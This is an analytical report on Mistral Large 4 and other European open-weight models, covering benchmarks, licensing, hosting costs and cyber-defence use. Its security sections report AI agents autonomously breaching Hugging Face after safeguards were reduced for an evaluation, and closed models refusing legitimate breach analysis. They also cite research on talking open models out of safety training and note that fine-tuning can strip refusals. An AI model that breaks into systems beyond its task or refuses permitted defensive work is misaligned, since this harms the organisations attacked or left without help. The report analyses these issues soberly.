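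Security and industrial motives can conflict. A security chief with a fixed budget would store the best weights from any country, rent or buy enough chips, and rehearse switching to them. A minister for industry would want the same money to go to a European developer, even if its model found fewer flaws. Their interests are closer over the long term, because a European developer needs paying customers to train its next model. Stock called Large 4 "a turning point for Europe" because the continent could now build on models of its own and "not only the application layer". That is an industrial hope, but governments that want European weights in five years have a security reason to share it.

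## Mistral Large 4 and the other European open-weight models

Mistral Large 4 is the strongest open-weight model from a European company, so much of the case for sovereign models in Europe depends on what it can do. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and two former Meta researchers founded its developer, the Paris company Mistral, in April 2023. Mensch says the company has raised about $6 billion in three years (Le Monde Informatique, *Mistral AI ouvre les poids de son modèle Large 4*, 2026).

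Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. It takes text and images as input and produces text, including code. Mistral opened a public preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, two days after the date given in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral also calls the model Le Chonk, after internet slang for a very fat cat. The name came from a joke that *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) traces to June, when fans invented a Mistral model with 30 trillion parameters and posted fake test results for it.

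### Training

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch rather than starting from another developer's weights, as many smaller national projects do. It used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen gives a rounder figure of 4,000 chips and says the training took roughly two months. Running 3,800 chips continuously for 60 days would supply about 5.5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that the cluster is in France and has a capacity of 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU.

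Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights. In this training, the model attempts a task many times, such as repairing a faulty program. Another program checks each attempt, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The method suits coding particularly well because a computer can test a repaired program by running it. Legal opinions and diplomatic briefings are much harder to check this way, which may help to explain why Large 4 improved so unevenly during those three weeks.

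Early testers also asked for more control over the length of the model's reasoning, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Like most recent models, Large 4 can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which improves its answers to hard questions but takes time and computing power. Users can now choose low, medium or high reasoning for each request. High is the default, but Mistral recommends low for simple tasks and medium for everyday work.

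### Mixture of experts

Large 4 uses a design called mixture of experts. A language model consists of a stack of layers and processes text in tokens, which are words or word fragments. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead has much of each layer divided into blocks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. In Large 4, the router sends each token to 4 of 128 experts, and one further expert processes every token. The division of labour among the experts emerges during training and is usually hard to interpret, and the experts are not specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry.

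The advantage is less computation per token. The weights the model uses for a token are its active parameters, and each requires roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 needs about 100 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 2.1 trillion. Mistral's Medium 3.5 is a dense model with 128 billion parameters, so Large 4 is eight times as big but does less than half as much arithmetic per token.

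The figures of 49 billion and 52 billion active parameters describe the same model, according to Maier, so the difference does not reflect a change since the preview. The higher figure, which some reports give, includes the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into numbers at the start and back into text at the end.

The design does not save memory, because the next token may need any of the 128 experts and the operator has to keep all of them loaded. A mixture-of-experts model therefore costs more per user for a ministry with forty users than for a company that serves thousands from the same machines.

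### General ability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. They include office work, coding, physics problems and questions that check whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. On the company's *Mistral* page, which compares Mistral's models, Large 4 scores 26 points at high reasoning and 23 at medium. Medium 3.5, which came out about six months earlier, in spring 2026, scores 5.

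Mistral Large 4's score of 26 is modest compared with those of other companies' models. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) compares it with scores from 29 October. Two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had 32 points each. The best closed models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 59 and 58. Maier found that Large 4 ranked tenth among 23 models in early November.

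In its launch post, Mistral described the model as "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". As Maier points out, this wording leaves out China, where the strongest open models come from. Mistral is more candid in the technical description published with the weights, where it ranks Large 4 as the best open-weight model from the West but behind the leading Chinese ones.

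The three weeks of extra training had little effect on general ability. Artificial Analysis gives the preview 25 points and the finished model 26. But the average time per task fell from 24.9 minutes to 15.0. The cost per task fell from $4.21 to $2.06, though Mistral roughly halved its prices over the same period, which could account for most of the drop.

### Coding

Mistral's boldest claim outside cyber security is that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test it cites most, a model has to complete tasks on a computer's command line without help. The preview scored 28 per cent and the released model 41 per cent, against 40 per cent for GLM-5.3. That is a large gain in three weeks, but a one-point lead over GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that Large 4 is the better coder.

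FrontierCode 2.0 is harder to prepare for because Cognition, which runs it, keeps the tasks private. It tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. Mistral also paid for a comparison in which the data company Surge showed graders two answers to the same coding request without telling them which model wrote each. The table shows these results alongside the Intelligence Index and its costs. The index figures come from Artificial Analysis, as reported by KIberblick, and Mistral published most of the others.

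| Measure | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (points) | 26 | 32 | 32 | no figure | 58 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (%) | 41 | 40 | 31 | 21 | no figure |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 17.3 | 46 |
| Graders who preferred Large 4 to this model (%) | – | 64 | 56 | 64 | 22 |
| Cost per Intelligence Index task | $2.06 | $5.01 | $0.60 | no figure | no figure |

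Large 4 scores highest of these open models on both coding tests, though its lead over DeepSeek on FrontierCode is again tiny. The graders also preferred it to all three Chinese rivals. Claude Opus 5.5 scores more than twice as high as Large 4 on FrontierCode, and graders preferred its answer to Large 4's in 78 per cent of cases. A European company that switches from the best American model to Large 4 would notice the difference in its programmers' daily work.

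Large 4's results on the Coding Agent Index, also from Artificial Analysis, are less flattering. Le Monde Informatique ranked it first among open models on this index, but Mistral's own post says only that its score of 48 per cent is "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3's. At the preview, Mistral had announced a higher score of 49.8 per cent, which is the simple average of its scores on three coding tests, Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA. If the index was still calculated this way at the end of October, the total could have fallen despite a 13-point rise on Terminal-Bench only if the average of the other two scores fell by about nine points.

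A change in the tests is the more likely explanation. *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), published in the French trade magazine LeMagIT, mentions that Artificial Analysis had revised and corrected its tests. It concludes that the new results show the model's shortcomings in programming but support Mistral's claims about cyber security. Mistral presented the release in almost the opposite way, putting coding first. Both readings are defensible, because Mistral compares Large 4 mainly with other open models, and the gaps look much larger when it is compared with the best closed ones.

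Any lead among open models may also be short. KIberblick reported that Moonshot AI planned to release another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November, with a score of 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, above even Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at 60.9 per cent. A buyer who chose Large 4 on 29 October because it topped that test would have had less than a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro was due.

### Price and speed

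Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis found a task cost over four times as much on the Mistral Large 4 preview as on comparable open models. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called this the model's biggest flaw. Mistral then cut its API prices from $1.36 to $0.70 per million input tokens and from $4.18 to $2.10 per million output tokens.

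The finished model also uses 47 per cent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index, which saves a lot of money when a coding agent works for hours. It runs at 161 tokens per second, and only two models in KIberblick's comparison are faster. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores six points higher on the Intelligence Index at less than a third of the cost per task, so a customer who cares only about price and general ability has little reason to choose Large 4. The remaining reasons to choose it are its coding and cyber results, its speed and its European origin.

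### The licence

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 under a licence it wrote, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. It is based on the MIT licence, a short text that lets people do almost anything with software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Users may run, modify, further train and share the model, including for profit. Anyone who shares the weights only has to include the licence notice.

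The one large exception is companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, which need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. KIberblick explains that this covers businesses that let outsiders reach the model through an API or a hosted connection and largely control its inputs, settings or training data, but not products that use the model for a fixed function or services that only pass requests on to a model someone else runs. According to KIberblick, internal use is free in any case.

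For example, a Belgian hospital could install Large 4 on its own machines and use it to search patient records without asking Mistral. A software company could sell the hospital a program that drafts discharge letters with Large 4. But a Belgian cloud company that wanted to offer ten hospitals open access to the model through an API would have to negotiate with Mistral first. A product with a chat window where customers can type whatever they like is harder to classify, because the exception applies when customers have "meaningful control over the inputs" and the licence doesn't define that phrase.

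The restriction is short but matters for sovereignty. Most hospitals and town councils can't afford the hardware for a model this size, so their obvious sovereign option is to rent access from a European host. Mistral can refuse that host a licence or set the licence's price. A customer could probably avoid the problem by renting bare machines and installing the model itself, but would then need engineers who know how to run it. Mistral's reason for the rule is understandable. Without it, a large cloud company could sell access to Large 4 for less than Mistral, which has to recover the cost of training the model.

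Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* concludes that the model is open-weight but not open source, because of this restriction and because Mistral has not published the full training data. Mistral advertises a "clear lineage from inception to release", but outsiders can't check it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no information about the data used for either the main training or the later fine-tuning of that model, Mistral's previous flagship. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, also found in its *Mistral Transparency Report* that Mistral provides no information about its training data. Mistral has promised a detailed technical report on Large 4. Until it publishes one, the argument that European weights are more trustworthy than Chinese ones depends on trust in the company and in European law, because a ministry can't inspect the origins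 of either.

### Mistral's earlier open models

Mistral has used many different licences. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, in 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use, including selling hosted access, and gives users rights to relevant patents. It used the same licence for most of its smaller models but kept tighter control over its larger and more commercial ones. Mistral's *Model weights* lists an earlier version of Mistral Large under a research licence and the coding model Codestral under a "non-production" one.

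Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Its Apache 2.0 licence is unusually permissive for a flagship model and lets a European cloud company sell access to it without asking permission. Large 4 is much stronger, but the company would need permission to sell access to it.

Mistral deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026, two days after it released the weights of Large 4, and told customers to use Large 4 for new projects. Companies usually remove deprecated models from their APIs eventually. If Mistral removes Large 3, a bank that uses it through the API will have to switch to another model and test its systems again, but a bank that downloaded the weights can keep running it on its own machines.

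Medium 3.5 has a "modified MIT" licence, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Is Now Open Weight*. Developers can add any condition to the MIT text, so this label reveals little about the terms. For Devstral 2, a coding model, Mistral had already added a condition that gives no rights to a company whose group earns more than $20 million a month worldwide. If Medium 3.5 has the same condition, a big European bank would need to buy a licence to run it on its own servers, while a small hosting company could sell access to it freely. Under Large 4's licence, the bank could run the model on its own servers without buying a licence, but the hosting company could not freely sell access to it.

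Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is somewhere in between. According to KIberblick, a hosting company needs an agreement with Moonshot only if its group earns at least $20 million, and very large products must display the model's name. A small European host may therefore find it easier to offer the Chinese model than the French one.

### Running Large 4 on your own machines

Anyone can download Large 4, but running it takes a lot of memory. Its 1.05 trillion weights take up 2.1 terabytes (TB) when stored at 16 bits each, 1.05 TB at 8 bits and about 0.53 TB at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits usually makes a model slightly less accurate, so an operator should repeat its own tests on the smaller version before relying on it.

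The weights have to fit in the AI chips' own memory, because ordinary computer memory is too slow. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes and its B300 chip 288. The table shows how much memory three groups of chips would have left after loading the weights.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Left on four B200s (0.72 TB) | Left on four B300s (1.15 TB) | Left on eight B300s (2.3 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
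| 16 | 2.1 TB | does not fit | does not fit | 0.2 TB |
| 8 | 1.05 TB | does not fit | 0.1 TB | 1.3 TB |
| 4 | 0.53 TB | 0.2 TB | 0.6 TB | 1.8 TB |

The model needs the remaining space for working memory, where it stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. Large 4 can take in up to a million tokens at a time, about the length of several long novels, and each user needs a separate store. An operator who has little memory left after loading the weights can serve only a few people at once, or only short documents.

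The official guidance fits this arithmetic. KIberblick cites software documentation that specifies eight B300 chips for the standard version. Mistral also offers a compressed 4-bit version, in the NVFP4 format, which Stanciuc says runs on four B200s or B300s. It takes up about 0.59 TB rather than 0.53 TB, because NVFP4 adds a shared scaling factor for every 16 weights, raising the average to about 4.5 bits per weight. Four B200s can hold that, but they leave little memory for serving many users at once.

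An organisation would normally buy a complete server with eight B300 chips. Prices vary a good deal between resellers, but half a million dollars is a reasonable assumption. At Mistral's API prices, a task of the kind in the Intelligence Index costs $2.06, so the same sum would pay for about 243,000 of them. Over a four-year life, the server would have to complete about 166 such tasks a day to match the API on purchase price alone. It draws about 14 kilowatts, so at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity adds roughly $25,000 a year and raises the break-even point to about 200 tasks a day. The operator must also pay for cooling and engineers, and for a second server if the service has to survive a breakdown.

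Each of these long tasks takes the model about 15 minutes on Mistral's own service, and a server can work on many at once. A bank with a few hundred programmers could easily generate 200 tasks a day. A town council almost certainly couldn't, so it shouldn't expect to save money, though it might decide that continuity and confidentiality are worth the high price.

Smaller organisations can use smaller or compressed models. Mistral says that a compressed version of Large 3 runs on a single server of older H100 or A100 chips, which many universities and companies already own. Mistral Small 4 has the same arrangement of 128 experts as Large 4 but only 119 billion parameters, so its weights would take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits and fit on one large chip. It scores 4 on the Intelligence Index and costs 4 cents per task, and it might be good enough to sort letters or summarise meetings.

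### The other European models

Mistral is the only European developer of open-weight models on this scale. Most of the other well-known efforts are public or academic projects, which have focused on languages and transparency and trained much smaller models.

| Model | Developer | Largest size | Languages | Release | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.05 trillion | over 160 in the training data | October 2026 | weights; hosting companies need a licence |
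| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 70 billion | over 1,000 in the training data | September 2025 | weights, code and the means to rebuild the data; Apache 2.0 |
| TildeOpen | Tilde, Latvia | 30 billion | 34 | September 2025 | weights; licence requires only attribution |
| EuroLLM | European universities and companies | 22 billion | 35, including all 24 EU languages | first large version December 2024 | weights; Apache 2.0 |
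| OpenEuroLLM | about 20 European organisations | 2 billion (reference models) | one main language per model | first models 2025 | weights of early research models |
| Pharia-1 | Aleph Alpha, Germany | 7 billion | mainly English, German, French and Spanish | August 2024 | weights for research and education only |

Apertus is the most open of these models. Its developers published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the scripts that assemble the training data. A public body can therefore find out what Apertus was trained on, which isn't possible with Large 4 or any of the leading Chinese models. In theory, another laboratory could retrain Apertus. The developers also excluded text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if the request came after the text was collected. Apertus is the best European example of a model that outsiders can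 inspect and change, but it is much weaker than Large 4 at demanding work such as long coding tasks.

The larger version of Apertus is a dense model, so it uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each token, more than the 49 billion that Large 4 uses as a mixture-of-experts model. But it needs only a fifteenth as much memory as Large 4. At 8 bits it fits on a single B200 chip, so a hospital or a small university could run it.

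Many models split Latvian or Estonian words into more tokens than English words, so the same sentence takes more computation to process, and they were trained on less text in those languages. Large American and Chinese developers have had little commercial reason to solve these problems, which TildeOpen and EuroLLM address. Tilde, a translation company in Riga, designed TildeOpen to split words in a way that treats European languages roughly equally. It released TildeOpen as a base model, which other developers have to train further before it can follow instructions reliably. EuroLLM covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, and its 9-billion-parameter version is small enough to run on a good gaming computer. These models could be useful to a translation office or a court, but they were not designed to find software flaws.

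OpenEuroLLM, a separate project from EuroLLM, started in February 2025 to build a family of fully open models for all the EU's official languages. Its early models were small reference models that help researchers compare training data in different languages, and they are not meant for office use. Large 4's training data also covers every official EU language, which weakens the case for a separate multilingual model unless the public projects can offer better quality in the smaller languages or full access to their training data.

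Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, shows how hard it is for a European company to keep competing on general language models. German politicians and investors once treated it as the country's answer to OpenAI. In 2024 it moved away from that competition and towards software that helps governments and companies use AI, including models made by others. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said at the time that a European language model was not enough of a business on its own. In August 2024 the company released Pharia-1, a model with 7 billion parameters, under a licence that does not allow commercial use.

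If Mistral stopped publishing weights or fell behind, no other model in the table could replace Large 4 for difficult coding, and European users would probably need Chinese or American models for anything newer.

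## What open-weight models offer cyber defenders

Customers can be stuck even when a supplier keeps a model available, because the model may refuse their requests. Most customers seldom notice this, but security teams are more exposed. They handle the same flaws, tools and malicious code as attackers, and a closed model may not be able to distinguish defenders from attackers. Mistral's pitch to defenders depends heavily on this problem. According to Franzen, the company argues that businesses cannot rely entirely on closed providers whose safety systems may reject legitimate work and whose moderation policies change.

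### What a model does for a security team

The security team at a bank that writes its own payment software might start by having an AI agent review the code. An agent is a model that can run tools and act on the results over many steps. It reads the files and looks for mistakes that an outsider could exploit, such as copying a customer's message into memory without checking its length. It then writes a report on each suspected flaw.

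Many of these reports are wrong. *Beyond the Model*, from the American security company CrowdStrike, puts the false-positive rate of a generic approach at nearly 80 per cent. The rate fell to about 20 per cent when the same class of models worked within CrowdStrike's structured workflow. If these rates are the share of reports that are wrong, a bank whose agent finds 100 real flaws would have to read about 500 reports with the generic approach and 125 with the workflow. CrowdStrike sells the workflow, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the result suggests that a bank could gain more from a good procedure than from a slightly better model.

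The team also sorts alerts from monitoring software, which on a large network can produce thousands a day, most of them harmless. A model can read each alert alongside the surrounding log entries, discard those that are clearly harmless and group those that seem related. It can also write detection rules, the patterns that monitoring software uses to recognise known kinds of attack. Mistral says Large 4 proved useful in internal testing for writing these rules, deciding which flaws to fix first and analysing malware, though this claim is based on the company's own impressions rather than benchmark results.

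When someone outside the bank reports a flaw, the team has to find out whether it is real. Many organisations run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such reports. As Stanford AI Lab explains, a report gives the details of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, and the organisation's experts then check it. Vulnerability reproduction means triggering the flaw in a test environment, usually with a specially made file or message known as a proof of concept. If the program crashes or reveals data it should protect, the flaw is real. A model can often build the proof of concept from the written report, a task that might otherwise take a specialist hours or days.

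The proof of concept also helps test the repair. The model changes the code, rebuilds the program and runs the proof of concept again. With a good patch, the program no longer crashes and still passes its ordinary tests. Those tests are necessary because a model could stop the crash by removing the feature that caused it. A programmer should still read the change before it goes into a live payment system.

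Security teams also attack their own finished systems to find weaknesses, which is known as penetration testing. According to Stanciuc, some customers already use Large 4 for this, running specialised agents that probe their applications for ways in and write up what they find.

If an intruder does get in, the team has to work out what happened. It reads the logs, decodes any malicious programs and lists the passwords and keys that the intruder may have taken. A model's speed is especially valuable here because the team can't be sure that it has shut the intruder out until the list is complete.

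### Why confirming a flaw looks like an attack

A proof of concept that crashes the bank's test server could also crash its real one. With more work, an attacker may be able to turn the crash into control of the server. A defender who asks a model for a proof of concept is therefore asking for part of an attack, often in the same words an attacker would use.

The developer of a closed model has two main safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to refuse some requests, and it may also run a classifier that screens what users send. Both rely mostly on the text of the request, but the text can't establish the facts that distinguish a defender from an attacker, such as who owns the software, whether the owner has given permission, and what the user will do with the result. An attacker can write the same explanation as a defender.

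Requests to review or repair code look less suspicious because they produce a list of problems or a fix. Investigating a breach is more likely to trigger a provider's safeguards because the team has to paste in the intruder's actual commands and programs. A cautious provider that can't tell who is asking may reasonably refuse, since delaying a defender is less harmful than what an attacker might do with the help, such as break into a hospital.

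Self-hosting removes the provider's classifier, which is part of the online service, not the weights. The model's trained refusals remain, but both the team and an attacker who downloads the same weights can weaken them with further training. Mistral says Large 4 handles legitimate defensive work without unnecessary refusals and declined 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests in the company's tests.

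### The 82 per cent result

Mistral's main evidence comes from CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark in which an agent has to find a flaw, trigger it with a proof of concept, and write a patch. The full benchmark consists of 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. They are memory-safety bugs in programs written in C and C++, languages that leave the programmer to manage memory. Such bugs let a program read or write memory that it should not touch.

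The preview of Large 4 scored 82 per cent in early October 2026, which Mistral says is the highest score of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest closed models, scored near zero. Mistral attributes their low scores to refusals and presents the difference as a practical advantage of its own model.

A model's score on a test like this is the share of tasks it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those attempts. A model that would succeed at every task but attempts only one in fifty scores 2 per cent, while a less skilled model that attempts everything and succeeds four times in five scores 80 per cent. The score therefore depends on willingness as well as skill, so a near-zero score for a model that refuses is almost no evidence of how skilled it is.

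Other tests show that closed models are very capable at this kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test on which Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. On CyberGym, a test related to CyberGym-E2E, LLM Stats lists 83.1 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 81.8 for GPT-5.5 and 78.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. Scores on the two CyberGym tests are not directly comparable, but older closed models could clearly do similar work when they did not refuse.

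The result still matters for a bank that has only an ordinary account with Anthropic or OpenAI. Opus 5.5 will probably refuse if the bank asks it to reproduce and patch a flaw of this kind, while Large 4 will usually give a working answer. This does not show that Large 4 is better at finding bugs.

Refusals may affect the scores of open-weight models too. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored only 29 per cent, while GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74 per cent. A difference in skill is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially as GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model on a separate cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The safety work that Z.ai planned before releasing GLM-5.3's weights may have made the model refuse more. If it were exactly as skilled as GLM-5.3 Flash, it would have had to refuse about three-fifths of the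 tasks to score 29 per cent. A team that downloads weights to avoid refusals should therefore check whether its chosen model refuses the tasks it needs done.

The version of Large 4 that Mistral released on 29 October scored 79 per cent, three points below the preview. Mistral's release announcement described "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity in the three weeks since the preview, but this test does not show them. The drop could be due to chance or to additional safety training.

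### The Cyber Index and other tests

CyberGym-E2E is one of three benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which combines them into a single score for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index on 25 September with industry partners IBM, Nvidia, Vercel and Collinear AI. Large 4 scores 51 per cent on the index.

The table compares Large 4 with other open-weight models on the index, CyberGym-E2E and a third test, which covers websites and APIs and comes from BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* Mistral published the index scores, and the CyberGym-E2E scores come from a Mistral chart that Stanciuc reproduces.

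| Model | Developer's country | CyberGym-E2E (%) | Cyber Index (%) | BB Arena (labs solved out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 76 | 57 | 21 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 79 | 56 | no figure |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 79 | 51 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | China | 74 | 50 | no figure |
| Kimi K3 | China | no figure | 41 | no figure |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 29 | 36 | no figure |
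| Beam 1.0 | United States | no figure | 34 | no figure |

Large 4 comes third on the index, behind two Chinese models. Stanciuc reports that Mistral called it the strongest open model for cyber defence, which these scores contradict. LeMagIT, however, concludes that Artificial Analysis's tests prove Mistral's claims about cybersecurity. A weaker version of Mistral's claim is well supported, because Large 4 is close to the best Chinese models and far ahead of Beam, the only other Western model in Mistral's comparison.

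Large 4's position is due in large part to its CyberGym-E2E result. If the index is a simple average of its three benchmarks, 26 of the model's 51 points come from that test. Large 4 would then average about 37 per cent on the other two, compared with the mid-forties for MiMo and slightly more for DeepSeek. On the same assumption, a closed model that refuses all the CyberGym-E2E tasks cannot score more than 67 per cent on the index. Mistral said in October that the preview ranked among the top five models in the world, and that ranking may therefore partly reflect its rivals' refusals.

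Memory-safety bugs are also only part of what defenders deal with. A bank's website and customer login, for example, are at least as exposed to attackers as its C code. Vals AI, which runs a similar test of reproducing and patching flaws, cautions that most of its tasks do not cover web applications, identity systems, malware analysis or network intrusion.

BB Arena fills some of this gap. Each model works as an agent against 100 private practice systems, called labs, without access to the source code. A lab counts as solved only if the agent proves that it has completed all four stages. In the results of 25 November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 labs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, and Large 4 solved 3. The scoring is harsh, because an agent that completes three stages gets no credit, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 solved none. But the difference between Large 4 and DeepSeek, whose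 weights are also open, is too large to dismiss as chance.

Mistral prefers to cite Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, of which Large 4 solves 93 per cent. These exercises are public, so their solutions may have been in the model's training data. BB Arena's labs are private, so its result better indicates how Large 4 would perform on an unfamiliar web application. A bank could reasonably use Large 4 to confirm and patch flaws in C code, but it should test the model thoroughly before relying on it to probe the bank's website.

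### The Hugging Face breach

The best evidence that refusals can hinder defenders in a real emergency comes from the July breach at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a break-in carried out entirely by autonomous AI agents. They got in through the systems that process datasets, collected credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

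At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The next day OpenAI said publicly that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had caused the breach during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

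Hugging Face used AI at two stages of its defence. First, a language model that sorted its security alerts helped to connect the signals that exposed the break-in. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's fuller report of 27 July, explains that the system had given the alerts too low a priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

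The second stage was the investigation. The intruder's log contained more than 17,000 actions, far too many to read by hand. The team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate the real damage from decoys. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

The July disclosure did not name these models, but the later report identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work", according to the report as quoted in Fortune (2026). According to noze's summary, the models' safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. Fable had returned to the market only two weeks earlier with a stricter classifier, which may have contributed to the refusals.

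Hugging Face's team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed version of it on its own machines. The agents finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Self-hosting also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems. A company that uses an outside API to investigate a breach may have to send the provider the secrets it is trying to protect.

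CAISI's tests show that GLM-5.2 was weaker at hacking than the best models, but it was good enough to read logs and decode an intruder's programs, which takes less skill than inventing a new attack. At this stage, a private model that would do the work was more useful than a stronger one that refused.

Speaking about the incident, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026), "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His company's business depends on open models, so he has a clear interest in making that case. In its more measured disclosure, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

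The case supports having open weights available but does not show that they need to be European, since the model used was Chinese. Hugging Face also had specialist staff and suitable chips. A regional hospital in the same position would probably have neither, and would need a security company to run the model for it.

### What security companies have tested

Orange Cyberdefense, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Orange, could provide that kind of service. It has more than 3,300 experts and 36 detection centres worldwide. It announced in a press release that it would get early access to a variant of Large 4 optimised for cybersecurity. It plans to use the variant first for penetration tests, technical audits and breach investigations, running it on computers in Europe. It will control who has access and keep a record of what the model does, and its experts will remain responsible for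 all critical actions.

Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) notes that Mistral AI and Orange Cyberdefense have announced new services but not yet given a launch date or a deployment timetable. Orange Cyberdefense also describes its choice of technology as "agnostic", so it can still use an American or Chinese model where that suits a customer better.

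Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested Large 4 on its internal benchmark for source-code security. In a statement that Mistral published, it reports that the model matched other frontier cyber models on recall, at an attractive cost. Recall, the share of real flaws that a model finds, can mislead on its own because a model that marked every line of code as suspicious would score perfectly. The statement would be more useful to a buyer if it also gave the number of false alarms and named the other models.

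Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, reports a more concrete result in *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026). The company tested its web application firewall, a filter that blocks malicious requests before they reach a website, with a tool that adjusted each new request according to whether the firewall had blocked or passed the previous ones. The test covered six categories of attack in a staging environment, a copy of the system set aside for testing. It found gaps in detection that Cloudflare considered worth fixing and that a fixed list of test attacks might have missed because it cannot adapt. The article appeared a week before the preview of Mistral's Large 4, so it is evidence that such testing is useful in general, but not evidence for Mistral's model.

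Cloudflare also rents out access to open-weight models, and an incident on its service shows a risk of not self-hosting. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake triggered a bug in the software running GLM-5.3, and that the bug exposed parts of the model's working memory to other requests. Cloudflare has dealt with the problem, but a bank using the service at the time to examine stolen passwords would have had reason to worry, even though the model's weights were open.

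Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, has tested how easily users can talk open-weight models out of their safety training. AI CERTs' *Mistral Bets Big on Cyber-Focused LLMs for European Banks* cites a success rate of 92.78 per cent from this research. That figure does not show how well the models would help a defender. Cisco also has access to Anthropic's Mythos as a partner in Project Glasswing, so it has less need of an open-weight model than a European bank without such access. AI CERTs reports that Mistral is courting such banks.

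### Trusted access programmes

Project Glasswing is a trusted access programme that gives vetted users a closed model with fewer cyber restrictions. LRQA's *The Defenders Window* discusses it alongside OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber. These programmes address the cause of the refusals by checking in advance who the user is, which the provider can't tell from the text of a request.

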